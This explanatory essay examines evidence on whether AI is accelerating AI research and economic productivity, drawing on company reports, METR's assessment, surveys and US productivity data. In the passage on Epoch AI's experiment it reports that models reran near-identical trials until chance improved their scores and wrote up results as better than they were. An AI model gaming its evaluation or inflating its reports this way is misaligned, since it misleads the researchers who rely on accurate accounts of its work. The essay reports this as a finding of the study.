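If the research loop is beginning, it should appear first inside AI companies, which employ many programmers and have the best models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the work of writing code that serves models to users.

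The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise could come from researchers learning what to delegate. Even so, a rise of this size matters more than it may seem. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. At a 23 per cent success rate, delegating takes an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, hardly less than doing the task alone. At 46 per cent it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher gets through about 40 per cent more tasks than by working alone. At 100 per cent it takes only the half hour of checking.

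In October the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days each day, eleven times as much as before. This figure measures activity, and OpenAI said in its September *Research acceleration* report (2026) that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

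Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on results. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

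The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

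Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea as well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training down, and at equal training time the figure was 15 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

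Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training, including GPT-6 Astra, scored higher but still did not match it. This suggests that carrying out an idea remains difficult too. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models have improved exceptionally fast. Kapoor and colleagues similarly report that expert reviewers rejected papers that agents had written on open-ended research questions. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks where success is easy to check and on tasks where it is not. As of December 2026, AI does a large and rising share of the defined tasks in AI research but has not replaced the researchers who choose the questions.

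### Who uses AI at work?

Surveys of AI use give figures from 13 to 88 per cent. Baily and colleagues compare surveys by the US Census Bureau, the consultancy McKinsey, the pollsters Gallup and Pew, and the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming:

| Survey | Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms that use AI | March 2026 | 17% |
| McKinsey | Firms that use AI, many of them large | November 2025 | 88% |
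| Gallup | US workers who have used AI at work | Late 2025 | 50% |
| Gallup | US workers who use it daily | Late 2025 | 13% |
| Pew | US workers who do some of their work with AI | September 2025 | 21% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Workers who have used generative AI | 2024 | nearly 40% |

The first two differ mostly because of firm size. The Census Bureau takes a representative sample of 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey surveys a group that it did not choose at random. For example, an economy might have 95 firms with 10 workers each and 5 with 1,000 each. If all the large firms and 14 of the small ones use AI, only 19 per cent of firms are users, but they employ 86 per cent of the workers. The surveys of workers differ in whether they count people who have tried a chatbot once or people who rely on one.

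Regular use matters most for productivity, so the most informative figure is probably the 13 per cent of workers who use AI daily. That is fast progress three years after ChatGPT appeared. By comparison, electric motors were still rare in American factories seventeen years after Edison's first power station. AI use is also concentrated, as new machinery was in the 1780s. In May 2026, 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors.

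A large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in the final product, as has happened in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. With k at 2.8, the bottleneck formula gives about the same rise in releases if coding makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release, and design, testing and approval make up the rest. Some of the extra code may also have been of little value.

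### Has productivity growth risen?

American labour productivity has grown faster since the pandemic. It grew about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group. Ten years at the higher rate would leave GDP per person 7 per cent higher than ten years at the lower rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports similar growth of 2.1 per cent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and such figures vary too much to show a trend.

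AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration, because growth picked up before ChatGPT existed, when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. AI could be contributing now. If the 13 per cent of workers who use it daily each produced 20 per cent more, total output would be 2.6 per cent higher, about as much as an extra 0.7 points of growth a year would add over four years. But 20 per cent across a whole job would be a large gain, and most of those workers started using AI late in the period.

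Syverson also checked whether productivity accelerated more in the sectors that use AI most, such as information and finance. It did, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens it most, because productivity there sped up a lot even though few retailers use AI. Excluding retail makes the correlation more than twice as strong, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping the worst-fitting sector is a poor way to test the idea.

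### What would tell a gradual spread from a break?

Productivity growth of 2 to 3 per cent over the next few years would be compatible with either gradual or abrupt effects. Syverson estimates that earlier general purpose technologies raised annual growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. An extra 1.25 points a year for fifteen years would leave output about 20 per cent higher than otherwise, whereas growth at Davidson's 30 per cent a year would double output in under three years. Several years of productivity growth above 5 per cent would be new for a leading economy and hard to reconcile with a gradual spread. Low figures would be harder to interpret, because measured productivity can omit part of a technology's contribution for more than a decade, as the J-curve describes.

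Evidence from research should arrive sooner. In a self-reinforcing loop, each improvement in AI takes less time than the last, even when companies stop adding staff and computers. The speed-up METR measured, to 1.9 times the old rate, could be a one-off gain, so the measurement will be more informative once somebody has repeated it a few times. It would also matter if agents in tests like Epoch AI's began to match human inventions they had never seen.

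The division of income is another sign to watch. Suppose that AI takes over 90 per cent of the work and does it at a tenth of the cost. If the remaining tasks are a bottleneck, they rise from 10 to 53 per cent of total costs, and much of the income goes to the people who do them. If AI can take over those tasks as well, labour's share of income should fall steeply. Outside software and offices, a break would also require machines that do physical work. People would see factories, power stations and robots being built before the output appeared in the national accounts.
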